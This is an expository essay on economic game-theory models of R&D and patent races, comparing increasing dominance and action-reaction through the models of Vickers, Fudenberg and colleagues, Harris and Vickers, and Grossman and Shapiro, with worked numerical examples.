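# Increasing dominance and action-reaction in economic models of R&amp;D and patent races

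## The question and how race models are built

In a research race, two or more parties work toward the same discovery, and the first to reach it takes all or most of the reward. The standard example is a patent race, in which two firms look for the same drug or the same cheaper way of making steel. One firm gets the patent, and the other has spent its money for little or nothing. Economists have modelled such races as games since about 1980, and much of their work is about whether the leader or the follower is more likely to make the next advance.

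If leaders tend to win again, a modest early advantage can grow into lasting control of a market, and most of the competition happens at the start. If followers tend to win, the lead keeps changing hands and all firms must keep competing.

Intuition doesn't settle the question. Rasmusen (1989), in the unpublished draft *A Theory of Rivalry*, called it the "Avis question", after the car-rental company that advertised itself as number two and therefore trying harder. He noted that several incompatible answers sound plausible: the follower loses heart and slows down, the leader grows smug and slows down, or the lead makes no difference. Real cases are also hard to interpret. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives the example of the sequencing of the human genome. Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998. The Project sped up and moved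 its target date from 2005 to 2003, yet Celera, which had started behind, completed a draft in 2000 and by his account won. He interprets this as a follower catching up, but the leader also sped up when challenged, so we can't tell from this episode alone which side was working harder.

The usual names for the two patterns follow John Vickers. His Oxford doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), considered two firms competing for a series of cost-cutting patents. Increasing dominance occurs when the firm with lower costs is the favourite to win the next patent, and action-reaction occurs when the firm with higher costs is the favourite. His 1986 article, *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations*, distinguishes the same patterns by outcome. Either one firm extends its technological superiority or technological leadership constantly changes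 hands.

### Effort, success and the gap

Vickers defined increasing dominance and action-reaction by which firm is more likely to win next. Other economists use the terms differently. Doraszelski, who complains about the confusion in a footnote, uses increasing dominance to mean only that the leader invests more than its rival. Rasmusen's definition requires both that the leader tries harder and that it tends to stay the leader. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, treat whether the leader works harder and whether the gap grows as one question, which is reasonable when the firms' current efforts are what change the gap.

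Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, distinguish "weak" increasing dominance, where leading firms invest more, from "strong" increasing dominance, where their market share rises. Weak dominance does not guarantee strong dominance. They derive strong dominance from weak in a special case, but they must also assume that total demand does not grow when all firms improve by the same amount.

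So there are three things to measure: who exerts more effort now, who is likelier to succeed next, and whether the expected gap grows. They can point in different directions at the same moment. Take a firm's hazard rate, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery given that nobody has made it yet. Suppose this rate is the sum of the firm's present effort x and the knowledge z it has built up from past work:

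h = x + z

Doraszelski's general version of the hazard rate is h = λx + γz^ψ, where λ and γ are the weights on current R&D effort x and accumulated knowledge z, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge brings rising or falling returns. In a hypothetical race with λ = γ = ψ = 1, a leader with z = 0.6 who has eased off to x = 0.3 has a hazard rate of 0.9 a year, and a follower with z = 0.2 and x = 0.5 has a hazard rate of 0.7.

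This is action-reaction if judged by effort, since the follower is working much harder, but increasing dominance if judged by who is more likely to succeed next. If a discovery comes at this moment, the probability that the leader makes it is 0.9/1.6, or 56%. Meanwhile, the gap in knowledge is shrinking. If knowledge grows at the rate of effort and does not decay, the follower gains 0.2 a year on a gap of 0.4.

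The gap can also tend to close even when the leader is more likely to have the next success, if the follower's successes are larger. For example, a leader five steps ahead might have a 60% chance of the next success, which would add one step to the lead, while a success by the follower would recover two steps because it is easier to find what somebody else has already found. The expected change in the gap is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 steps.

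Vickers's test of who wins the next success is the best basis for defining "increasing dominance" and "action-reaction". Effort is a less suitable test because it is an input, and a firm with a large stock of past work may need less of it. The gap between firms is also less suitable because it depends on the units used to measure progress. However, models often give results only about effort, and a separate argument is then needed to show who wins.

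### The parts of a race model

Nearly every model in this literature has the same few parts. One is the state of the race, s = (s₁, s₂), which records where the two competitors stand. In Doraszelski's model, s₁ and s₂ are the firms' stocks of knowledge. In a race with a fixed number of stages, they are the numbers of stages each firm still has to complete. In a tug-of-war, which a competitor wins by getting a fixed number of steps ahead, the state can be a single number, the gap between the competitors.

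Each competitor i chooses an effort xᵢ at cost c(xᵢ). Economists nearly always assume that cost eventually rises faster than effort. The common choice is c(x) = ½x², so doubling effort quadruples the cost. This assumption matters for the main question because it makes catching up in a short, intense sprint far more expensive than doing the same work over a longer time.

Competitor i's hazard rate hᵢ depends on its effort, and its chance of success over a very short time dt is hᵢ·dt. A constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years and a 39% chance of success in the first year. With two independent competitors, the rates add, so the average wait for the first success is 1/(h₁ + h₂). Competitor 1 succeeds first with probability h₁/(h₁ + h₂).

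The winner collects a prize of value V. Money counts for less the later it arrives, so at a discount rate r, a prize received after t years is worth V·e^(−rt) today. At r = 0.1, a prize ten years away is worth 37% of V today.

If efforts and hazard rates stay constant, and firms pay for research for as long as the race lasts, the expected profit of firm i is

Πᵢ = (hᵢV − c(xᵢ)) / (r + h₁ + h₂)

The numerator is what the firm expects to win per unit of time minus what it spends. Dividing by the denominator converts that flow into a present value. The denominator includes the rival's hazard rate because the rival may end the race at any moment, which is how one firm's effort hurts the other.

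The last part of a race model is a rule for predicting behaviour. In a Nash equilibrium each firm's plan is the best reply to the other's, but this requirement is too weak for a race that lasts over time. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, gives an example. Suppose research is profitable for one firm but loses money if two firms continue to the end. A late starter announces that it will continue no matter what. If the early starter believes this, its best reply is to quit, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium in which the follower has driven out the leader. But if the early starter stayed in, the late starter would not want to carry out its threat.

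Economists therefore require subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. The players' plans must be best replies to each other from every point of the game onward, including points the players never reach. Vickers explains the idea with a running race in which running hurts, and hurts more at higher speed. A runner who starts well behind may give up because he knows that the leader could respond to any spurt he might reasonably make, and would find it worthwhile to do so. The leader can then jog to the finish.

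Many models also require the equilibrium to be Markov perfect. Plans must be subgame-perfect, and effort can depend only on the current state, xᵢ = xᵢ(s), not on how the competitors reached it or who behaved aggressively along the way. This restriction matters in races without a fixed end because, as Rasmusen points out, sufficiently patient rivals could otherwise sustain almost any pattern of effort by threatening long punishments for deviations. A theory that allows almost any pattern can't be used to answer the Avis question.

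### Why nobody leads in the first patent-race models

The earliest game-theoretic models have most of these parts but cannot address the question. Glenn Loury published the first in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a similar one in 1980. In both, each firm decides once how much research to do and pays for all of it at the start. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) has firms pay as they go until one succeeds. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets firms vary their effort over time. In all these models, a firm's hazard rate depends only on its current research effort, which in the simplest notation is hᵢ = xᵢ.

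The mathematical source of this is the exponential distribution. Let e^(−z) be the probability that z units of accumulated research are not enough for the discovery. Take a firm that has already done u units without success. The probability that another z units will also fail is

e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z)

and u has dropped out. A firm with ten years of failed experiments has exactly the same prospects as a firm that opened its laboratory this morning, in the way that a gambler who has rolled a die a hundred times without a six is no closer to one. Economists call such races memoryless.

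Lee and Wilde's version shows what follows for behaviour. A firm raises its effort until the marginal cost equals V − Π, the prize minus the value of still being in the race, since a success brings the prize and ends the race. With c(x) = ½x², no fixed cost and n identical firms, the equilibrium effort solves

(n − ½)x² − ((n − 1)V − r)x − rV = 0

When V = 1 and r = 0.1, a firm alone chooses an effort of about 0.36, each of two rivals chooses 0.70, and each of three chooses 0.81. In this model, then, each firm's effort rises with the number of competitors. Loury found the opposite for firms that pay up front. Vickers warns against reading too much into the difference, because Loury's model concerns a lump sum and this one a rate of spending, and a firm that spends faster in a shorter race may spend less in total. Past work does not enter the equation, so two rivals each choose 0.70 on the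 first day and still choose 0.70 after five years, whatever either has done in between.

Firms in Reinganum's model accumulate knowledge and can adjust their effort to their own stock and to their rivals', but in equilibrium their effort depends only on the date. It rises over time, partly because Reinganum discounted research costs but not the prize, and partly because the race has a fixed final date. Vickers reworked the model, discounting both the costs and the prize and letting the final date go to infinity. Effort is then constant at the level given by the equation above, because if no firm has succeeded by tomorrow, tomorrow's race is identical to today's.

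Vickers's second, lesser complaint was that these models treat rival firms' uncertainties as independent, so one firm's position gives no information about another's chances. At the opposite extreme, all firms need the same unknown amount of knowledge to make the discovery. A firm that is behind then cannot make the discovery immediately, because the leader has already reached that firm's level of knowledge without success. The follower has to catch up first and the leader has reason to stop it, which is the kind of contest the word "race" suggests.

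In a memoryless model, a firm with cheaper laboratories is more likely to win, but its advantage is the same on the last day as on the first, and neither firm can get ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a patent game of this kind is not a race. Vickers agrees, but adds that its inventors designed it for other purposes. The two rivals' equal efforts are not evidence that leads are unimportant, because neither firm ever has a lead to respond to.

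### Where later models differ

A model has a leader and a follower only if something from the past affects the race. Economists have modeled this effect in many ways, and their answers to the main question vary accordingly. Rasmusen concluded that general models are hard to construct because so many influences are at work, and that a model is useful when it isolates one of them convincingly. To interpret any given result, it therefore helps to know a few of its author's assumptions.

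Race models differ in how they treat the cost of effort. In the simplest model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm either does research at a fixed pace or quits. A late starter therefore cannot speed up to make up lost time, and under some conditions it drops out even if its rival's head start is arbitrarily small (epsilon-preemption). Where firms can choose their pace, the outcome depends on how steeply costs rise with effort and on whether further progress costs the leader more than it costs the follower.

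The loser can also profit from the innovation. Doraszelski gives it a smaller payoff from imitation, and as that payoff approaches the winner's, each firm becomes content to let the other do the R&D. The competitors may also value winning differently. Vickers and Christopher Harris studied a race in which one competitor wants only to keep the other from winning.

If the path to the discovery has separate stages, a follower can jump ahead by completing a stage before the leader does, but it cannot do so if progress consists only of time spent on research.

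Past work can carry over as skill, some of which is lost when staff leave, or as experiments still under way. In Doraszelski's example, a laboratory grows bacterial cultures, and its chance of a result today depends on how many cultures it started weeks ago. Which competitor works harder can depend on whether each addition to this accumulated work is worth more or less than the last.

Finally, race models differ in what rivals can see of each other's progress. A leader who observes every move can respond as soon as a follower speeds up. If the leader learns of the follower's progress late, the follower may already have caught up. In the model that Fudenberg and colleagues built on this idea, this delay keeps the follower in the race.

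## When a small head start ends the race

The fixed-pace race of Fudenberg and colleagues is the first of three models that they published in 1983. A firm's experience ω is the time it has spent on research so far, and its hazard rate μ(ω) rises with experience. Research costs c a year and the patent is worth V, so until somebody makes the discovery, a firm with experience ω expects to gain

μ(ω)V − c

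a year. For a beginner this is negative. It turns positive only once the firm has learned enough, so the early losses are an investment in better odds later.

Their main proposition assumes that a firm with the race to itself expects a profit over the whole programme, that two firms would expect a loss if both carried on until one made the discovery, and that one firm starts before the other, by however little. The first two assumptions make the race a natural monopoly, a market that can support one firm but not two. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that such a race has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the early firm does research until it succeeds and the late firm drops out at once. This is epsilon-preemption, named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity.

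### Why the later firm quits

Suppose a firm's hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each year of experience. The patent is worth 100, research costs 20 a year, and firms don't discount the future. A lone firm takes 4.0 years on average to win the patent, spends an average of 79, and makes an average profit of 21. If two firms start together and neither quits, the race lasts 2.8 years on average. Each firm spends an average of 56 for an even chance of winning 100, so it loses 6 on average.

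Now suppose one firm starts a month before the other. If both stayed to the end, the later firm would still win 49% of the time. It quits anyway, and we can see why by working backwards from a later date.

After 3.7 months, the early firm has enough experience to break even from then on, even against a rival that never gives up. Leaving would not recover what it has already spent, so it will stay. At that point the later firm has 2.7 months of experience. It would lose about 2 by continuing against a rival that is certain to stay, so it would leave by then.

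Both firms can work this out in advance. The early firm knows that if it stays in for 3.7 months, at a cost of about 6, it will have the race to itself, which is worth more than 20. The later firm knows that it will have to leave. Until then its research would cost 20 a year and bring in expected winnings of less than 3 a year, so it does better to stay out from the first day.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is a last date at which the leader might quit. After that date the leader is certain to stay. The follower has less experience than a leader that was willing to quit, so it must expect a loss and will leave. But just before that date, the leader can foresee that it will soon be alone in a profitable race, so it wouldn't quit. The leader therefore never quits, and the follower gains nothing by waiting for it to do so.

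In this model, the discovery date is random and either firm could make the discovery. Doraszelski classifies the paper under deterministic races, in which progress involves no luck, but that description doesn't fit. Luck cannot change which firm is ahead, however. As long as the leader keeps working, it always has more experience than the follower and is always the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable.

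The proof holds even for a head start of one day, which is a reason to be wary of it. In the example, a follower one day behind would lose only 0.07 by staying on at the critical date, on a patent worth 100. No real firm knows its own prospects that precisely, let alone its rival's. Fudenberg and colleagues concede at the end of their paper that once firms can differ in efficiency, it is no longer reasonable to assume that each knows the other's payoffs. They also take the starting dates as given. If a one-day lead decided the race, firms would presumably compete to open a laboratory first, and the model omits that competition.

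### What the result depends on

A small head start ends the race mainly because the example assumes that two competing firms would lose money. If research costs 15 a year instead of 20, two firms that start together each expect to gain about 8, and a follower one month behind still expects to gain 7, so it stays in whatever the leader does. Preemption is still possible in a race that can support two firms, but it takes a substantial lead. In this case, the follower has to be about 21 months behind before it would rather not begin.

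Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that a firm that stops research can never return. They argue that a pause could only worsen a firm's position, and that the rule is unnecessary if the race has a fixed last date and time moves in steps. Like the Markov restriction in other models, the rule is meant to exclude threats of long punishment. But pausing can make sense when results arrive late. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study an R&D race in which players see the outcome of each investment only after a lag. The players alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks, and the breaks disappear when the lag is short enough. The no-return rule is therefore harder to defend for a drug trial than for research in which a firm sees immediately whether it has succeeded.

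The fixed pace looks like the most artificial assumption, since the obvious response to a late start is to hire more people. Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the ability to speed up wouldn't be enough to save the follower, because a leader who sees the follower accelerate can do the same, leaving the follower still behind after spending more. In their model with two research speeds, epsilon-preemption returns as the delay in observing the rival approaches zero.

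Later models with variable effort give the follower better prospects. In Doraszelski's model, the follower eventually works harder than the leader. In *Closed-loop equilibrium in a multi-stage innovation race*, Judd (2003) solved races for small prizes and found no general rule for how a firm reacts to its rival's progress; the firm may well spend more. One difference seems to be the cost of staying in the race. In Doraszelski's model, the first bit of effort costs next to nothing, so a firm that is far behind can keep a small programme going and hope for luck. In the 1983 model, a firm must pay the full c every year or leave, which makes a follower with some chance of a lucky break much easier to drive out.

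### Leapfrogging in a race with two stages

The second model keeps the fixed pace, but luck can change the ranking. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as working out the concept behind a product, before it can start on the patentable design. All firms learn immediately when one of them finishes this first stage. A follower with less first-stage experience may still finish the stage first, which gives it a good immediate chance of the patent and leaves the former leader with none. This is leapfrogging, which differs from a follower winning by luck while still behind.

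Take a patent worth 100, a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year in each stage and a discount rate r of 0.05. Stage one costs 6 a year and stage two costs 10. Write θ for the hazard rate in stage two and c₂ for its cost. A firm that is alone in stage two is worth

M = (θV − c₂)/(r + θ) = (20 − 10)/0.25 = 40

If both firms have reached stage two, each is worth

W = (θV − c₂)/(r + 2θ) = (20 − 10)/0.45 = 22.2

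When one firm finishes stage one, its rival can at best catch up and share the second stage, which is worth 22.2. The chance of catching up is worth 0.2 × 22.2 = 4.4 a year, but pursuing it costs 6, so the rival quits. Before either firm has finished stage one, each can expect the other to quit if it finishes first, so finishing first is worth 40. The chance of doing so is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 a year, which exceeds the cost of 6, so both firms start.

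This race is a natural monopoly by the same test as before. A lone firm would expect a profit of 8, and two firms that never quit would each lose about 0.6. Yet both firms enter, each expecting to gain 4.4, because they know that whichever firm loses stage one will quit immediately. The race still ends in preemption, but as a result of a breakthrough rather than a few weeks' head start.

The head start gives no advantage here because the hazard rate in stage one is constant. If that rate rises with experience, the early firm does have an advantage, and Fudenberg and colleagues find a threshold of experience beyond which a firm will stay in the race even after its rival has reached stage two. In the example, a firm whose stage-one rate has risen to 0.27 a year is certainly past the threshold, since 0.27 × 22.2 is about 6. Depending on the numbers, the follower may never start, as in the one-stage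 race. It may work until the leader reaches the threshold and then quit, if neither firm has finished stage one by then. Or it may keep working and quit only if the leader finishes stage one before the follower reaches the threshold.

A breakthrough is worth more to the follower if it comes early. If the follower breaks through first while the leader is still below the threshold, the breakthrough is worth 40, because the leader will drop out. When the leader passes the threshold, that value drops to about 31, because the leader will stay in the race and may catch up. It then falls towards 22.2. Fudenberg and colleagues compare this with a race for a patent that a substitute product will make worthless on a known date, where a follower that competes at all sets itself a deadline.

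A small head start can still deter competition when the work is divided into stages. Reaching stage two first is itself a prize, so the argument for epsilon-preemption can also apply to the race for that prize. Fudenberg and colleagues expect this to happen if firms can vary their intensity and could use up the prize's value by racing hard enough.

### What it means to be far enough ahead

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) removes luck and relaxes nearly all the other restrictions. Two players start at given distances from a finishing line and take turns moving. At each turn, a player chooses how much to spend, and spending more moves it further. It can move at any speed, stay still at no cost, and start again after a pause. The prize may be worth more to one player than to the other. The player behind usually gives up, though one might expect these rules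 to make it put up more of a fight.

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, works through a small version of the race. The prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each player. At each turn, a player may stay put, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. A player with no rival would therefore take one step at a time.

The solution works backward from the finish line. A player one or two steps away can finish in a single turn without losing money, so if both players are that close, whoever moves first wins. Suppose instead that one player is two steps away and the other is three. If the player behind moves up, the leader spends 4 to finish in one turn and wins a prize worth at least 6. The player behind therefore gains nothing by moving up and stays put, so the leader can advance one step at a time.

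The next critical distance is four steps. From there a player can jump to safety at two steps for a cost of 4, then take the last two steps one at a time for 2 more, for a total of 6. From six steps, a jump of the same size would cost 4 and leave four single steps costing another 4, and the total of 8 is more than the prize. So the third critical distance is only five steps and the fourth is six, and no player starts from further away than that.

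The distances thus fall into four bands: one to two steps, three to four, five, and six. The player in the nearer band wins no matter who has the first turn, and its rival never moves. When both players are in the same band, the one with the first turn moves straight to a nearer band or to the finish, and wins.

Vickers calls these regions safety zones and trigger zones in his thesis, which contains the general proof. In its safety zone, a player behaves exactly as it would without a rival. In a trigger zone, the rival's presence changes only the winner's first move. Under fairly mild conditions on the cost of speed, the trigger zones shrink to a line as the time between moves gets shorter. The first player wins on one side of that line and the second wins on the other, so there is almost never any real competition.

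Where the line runs depends on more than distance. Vickers works out a case in which a player that spends at rate a moves at speed a^η, with η between 0 and 1. If η = ½, going twice as fast costs four times as much. Add a factor e for how efficiently each player turns money into progress, and call the players' distances X and Y. When both discount the future at the same rate, they are level if

X/(e₁V₁^η) = Y/(e₂V₂^η)

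A player that gets twice the speed for the same money is evenly matched with its rival when it is twice as far from the finish. Valuing the prize twice as much helps less. With η = ½, a player must value the prize four times as much as its rival to make up for being twice as far away.

The longer the race, the larger the head start an impatient player needs to be level with a patient one. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both players, η = ½, and they are equally efficient, but one discounts at 5% a year and the other at 20%. When the patient player is 2 units from the finish line, which is about a year's work at its own best pace, the impatient player has to be within 1.96 units to be level. When the patient player is 20 units away, or about twelve years' work, the impatient player has to be within 15.5.

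A firm can therefore be behind in research and still deter its rival from racing. Vickers's example is an established company with a sales network. A newcomer would have to build a network before it could sell the invention, so the patent is worth more to the established company. That company may also have more research experience and cheaper finance, and all three advantages move the line in its favour.

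The rival stays out because the winner would sprint if challenged, so the winner must be able to pay for a sprint it never has to run. Osborne gives an example with two players who are both three steps from the finish. If the rival stays out, the first mover walks to the finish and its debt never goes above 3. If the rival responded to the first step with a step of its own, the first mover would have to sprint, and its debt would reach 5. If a lender refused to go beyond 3, the first mover could not threaten to sprint, even though it never expected to borrow more.

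The threat also has to be visible, and here each player knows exactly how much the other values the prize and what it costs the other to move faster. Vickers acknowledges that the result is so stark partly because of this. Osborne suggests that a player unsure of its rival's costs might well enter the race and continue for as long as it had hopes of winning, so both would compete for a time.

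## Races in which every stage is uncertain

In the 1985 race of Harris and Vickers, progress involves no luck, so one player nearly always wins unopposed. That model can't show how two rivals adjust their efforts as one pulls ahead and the other perhaps catches up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) therefore analyses two races in which luck affects every step. The first is a tug-of-war, won by the player who gets N steps ahead, and the second is a multi-stage race, won by the first player to complete a fixed number of stages. Vickers had already solved a simple version of each by hand in his thesis.

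### The tug-of-war

In the thesis version, a player who works at rate x completes a step with hazard rate x and pays ½x² a year. The winner gets a prize V, and neither player discounts the future. Only the gap between the players matters. A player who is n steps ahead, or behind if n is negative, works at rate x(n). The value of that position, Q(n), is the player's expected winnings minus expected future costs.

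When one player is n steps ahead, its rival is n steps behind and works at rate x(−n). The next success takes the player either to Q(n+1) or to Q(n−1), so

Q(n) = [x(n)Q(n+1) + x(−n)Q(n−1) − ½x(n)²] / [x(n) + x(−n)]

The player chooses x(n) to make this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x(n) = Q(n+1) − Q(n)

With these costs, a player's effort equals the value it would gain from one more step. Substituting this back into the first equation gives

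½x(n)² = x(−n)·x(n−1)

If we replace n with 1 − n, the right-hand side is the same product in a different order, so x(n) = x(1−n). One consequence is that x(1) = x(0), which means that a player one step ahead works exactly as hard as it did when level. Another is that x(−n) = x(n+1), which turns the equation into

x(n+1)/x(n) = ½ · x(n)/x(n−1)

Each ratio is half the one before. Effort changes by a factor of 1 between level and one step ahead, then by ½, then by ¼. Multiplying these factors together gives the solution, which also holds for negative n:

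x(n) = 2^(−n(n−1)/2) · x(0)

The leader therefore works 2^n times as hard as the follower and takes the next step with probability 2^n/(1 + 2^n). The gains from all the steps between losing and winning must add up to V, which gives x(0) = 0.318V when N = 3. The full solution for that race, with V = 1, is:

| Steps ahead | Effort | Value of the position | Chance of taking the next step | Chance of winning the race |
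|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 20% | 4% |
| −1 | 0.159 | 0.045 | 33% | 19% |
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.204 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.522 | 67% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 80% | 96% |

The last column comes from two equations. Let p₁ and p₂ be a firm's chances of winning when it is one step and two steps ahead. A firm one step ahead extends its lead to two with probability 2/3 and otherwise falls back to an even race, so p₁ = (2/3)p₂ + (1/3)(1/2). A firm two steps ahead wins outright with probability 4/5 and otherwise falls back to a one-step lead, so p₂ = 4/5 + (1/5)p₁. Solving these gives p₁ = 21/26 and p₂ = 25/26.

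Some of this advantage comes from the leader having fewer steps left than its rival. If both players always worked equally hard, a player one step ahead would win 67% of the time and a player two steps ahead would win 83% of the time. The rest of the advantage comes from how the players respond to the gap.

The race also slows as the gap grows. The players' combined effort is 2x(0) when they are level, 1.5x(0) when one is a step ahead and 0.625x(0) when one is two steps ahead. With V = 1, the average wait for the next step rises from 1.6 years to 2.1 and then to 5.0.

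Vickers points out that the race approaches monopoly sooner if the same distance is divided into more, smaller steps. If a player has to get ten steps ahead to win, a one-step lead is only a tenth of the required distance, but a player with that lead wins 80% of the time, compared with 55% if the players always worked equally hard. This resembles epsilon-preemption, except that the follower never quits, though its effort soon becomes negligible.

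### Why effort is highest when the players are level

A player's effort equals the gain from its next success, so the differences between successive values in the table explain the pattern. A follower one step behind raises the value of its position only from 0.045 to 0.204 by drawing level, because both players spend heavily to break a tie. The discouragement effect is this reduction in effort when being behind lowers the follower's gain from its next success.

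When the players are level, one success raises the value of a player's position from 0.204 to 0.522, because its rival will then halve its effort. A player who leads by one also has 0.318 to gain, because another success would nearly decide the race. A player who leads by two already holds a position worth 0.841, so it has less left to gain and reduces its effort.

The leader works harder than the follower because its successes save money that the two players would otherwise spend competing, and the leader receives most of these savings. When the players are level, their positions are together worth 0.41 of the prize, and they expect to spend the other 0.59 on the race. The combined value rises to 0.57 when one player is a step ahead and to 0.85 when it is two steps ahead. A success by the follower narrows the gap and so reduces the combined value.

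The leader eases off partly because the model has no discounting. A player with no rival would work as slowly as possible, because slow work is cheaper and the prize loses no value with delay. The leader's only reason to hurry is that the follower might catch up.

### A race with a fixed number of stages

Vickers considered the tug-of-war less satisfactory as economics, because few real competitions take that form. In his multi-stage race, a player with m stages left faces a rival with n stages left. The costs and hazard rates are as before, and so is the reasoning:

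x(m,n) = Q(m−1,n) − Q(m,n)

½x(m,n)² = x(n,m)·[Q(m,n) − Q(m,n−1)]

The bracketed term in the second equation is what the player would lose if its rival completed a stage. The solution works backward from the last stage. When both players have one stage left, a player gets nothing if its rival succeeds, so the second equation gives Q(1,1) = ½x(1,1). The first equation gives x(1,1) = V − Q(1,1). Solving the two together gives an effort of 2V/3 and a value of V/3 for each player. These values are then used to solve the states in which one player has two stages left, and so on.

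The thesis gives these efforts for up to three stages, as fractions of V:

| Own stages left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

A small arithmetical slip affects two entries. The effort of 0.308 should be about 0.312, and 0.299 should be about 0.297.

When the leader is one stage from the end and the follower is two stages away, the leader works at a rate of 0.378 and the follower at 0.250. The leader therefore completes its last stage before the follower completes its next one with probability 0.378/0.628, or 60%. Otherwise the follower draws level, and each firm then has an even chance of winning. Overall, the leader wins the race 0.60 + 0.40 × ½ = 80% of the time.

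If both firms always worked equally hard, the leader would win 75% of the time, so the difference in effort adds only about five percentage points. In a three-stage race, the first firm to complete stage one wins 78% of the time, compared with 69% under equal effort. The follower therefore still wins more than one time in five, so Doraszelski's claim that races of this type are effectively over once a firm falls behind is too strong for a race this short.

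He also describes an intense battle at the outset, after which the winner finishes almost undisturbed. But in the table, competition is fiercest when both firms are in the last stage, where their combined effort is 1.33, more than twice the 0.60 at the start. A firm's distance from its rival can affect its effort more than its distance from the finish. When a leader whose rival has three stages left goes from two stages left to one, its effort drops from 0.31 to 0.17.

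Each stage is memoryless, so effort stays constant within a stage and changes only at breakthroughs. The hazard rate equals current effort, so the firm that works harder is always more likely to succeed next, and the expected gap grows. Both models show increasing dominance by any of the usual definitions.

### Steeper costs, discounting and fixed costs

Vickers did not claim that his results were general, but he saw no reason to think they held only for a narrow class of cost functions. In the 1987 article, Harris and Vickers show that in the tug-of-war the leader works harder than the follower and efforts rise as the gap closes. They show the same for the multi-stage race only under certain conditions.

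The exact numbers depend on quadratic costs. If effort in the tug-of-war costs x³/3 instead, so that speed becomes expensive more quickly, a player one step ahead works 7% harder than when level and its rival works 18% less hard. The leader then works only 1.3 times as hard as the follower. If effort costs x^1.5/1.5, so that speed is cheaper, a player that gets one step ahead halves its effort, but its rival cuts effort by almost 90%, leaving the leader working more than four times as hard as the follower. In both cases the leader works harder than the follower and their combined effort is lower than when they are level, but a small lead is much more decisive when firms can speed up cheaply.

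In *Racing under uncertainty*, Cao (2014) extended the discouragement effect to a more general class of cost functions, using a continuous version of the race in which the players may differ. An earlier draft with the same title (Cao 2010) gives explicit solutions for some cases.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a race of two equally difficult stages. They allowed any cost function in which each increase in speed costs more than the last, and added discounting and a fixed cost of staying in the race. They proved that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both firms speed up if the follower draws level. Their proof relies on the prize being worth more than the combined value of two firms tied in the last stage. This is true for the same reason that a tie greatly reduces the firms' values in the tug-of-war.

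The effect of one firm first taking the lead is less certain. The leader is closer to the prize, which makes it speed up if it discounts the future, but its rival may slow down, which lets the leader reduce its effort. With quadratic costs and no discounting, the two effects nearly cancel, and the leader's effort rises only from 0.36 to 0.38. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it rises from 0.35 to 0.47, while the follower's falls to 0.25. Discounting therefore strengthens increasing dominance in this example.

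Discounting can also make the leader willing to sell its lead. Grossman and Shapiro consider a licence that gives the follower the result of the first stage for a fee. The firms gain from this deal if their combined value is higher when they are tied in the last stage than when one is ahead. Without discounting, the combined value in their example is 0.67 when they are tied and 0.70 when one leads, so there is no deal. At a discount rate of 10%, the values are 0.61 and 0.59, so the firms gain from licensing. A second laboratory working on the last stage brings the prize sooner, and at this rate that benefit exceeds the cost of extra rivalry.

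No firm ever quits in Vickers's two models, but adding a fixed cost can restore preemption. Suppose each firm in the two-stage race must pay 5% of the prize every year to stay in, on top of the quadratic cost, and does not discount the future. Both firms start at an effort of 0.52. As soon as one completes the first stage, the other quits and the leader cuts its effort to 0.32. This race does fit Doraszelski's description of a hard fight at the start followed by an easy finish.

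### When a follower keeps up its effort

Several other models give the leader the advantage. Rasmusen found that in a race with a fixed number of periods, both players work harder when they are level, and the leader works harder than the follower in every period but the last. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987), the leader also invests more in a two-stage race, and competition is fiercer in the second stage than in the first. Laboratory support is weaker. *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), an experiment based on the multi-stage model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind.

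The leader works harder, but a follower does not necessarily slow down when it falls behind. Grossman and Shapiro varied the prize, the discount rate and the costs over wide ranges and never found a follower that sped up, but they constructed an example in which one could. Suppose a firm can work slowly at no cost, with a hazard rate of 1 a year, or fast at a cost of 27 a year, with a hazard rate of 2. The prize is 100 and there is no discounting.

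At the start, each firm does better working slowly if the other does, with an expected gain of 39.9, compared with 39.2 if it alone went fast. Once one firm completes the first stage, it goes fast because it needs only one more success to win the prize. The follower then goes fast too, since a slow follower would probably lose before it could catch up. Its expected gain is 14.9 if it goes fast and 14.4 if it goes slowly. Falling behind thus makes the follower double its effort, but only to the leader's level.

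This equilibrium is not unique with these numbers, though Grossman and Shapiro say it is. There is another in which both firms go fast from the first day. If its rival is going fast, a firm's expected payoff is 33.1 from going fast too and 31.5 from working slowly.

Judd found that a firm may spend more as its rival moves ahead, in a model where firms can divide their spending among several projects. He started with a prize of zero, for which nobody does any research, and calculated how behaviour changes as the prize becomes slightly positive. We therefore can't infer from his result how common such responses are when the prize is large.

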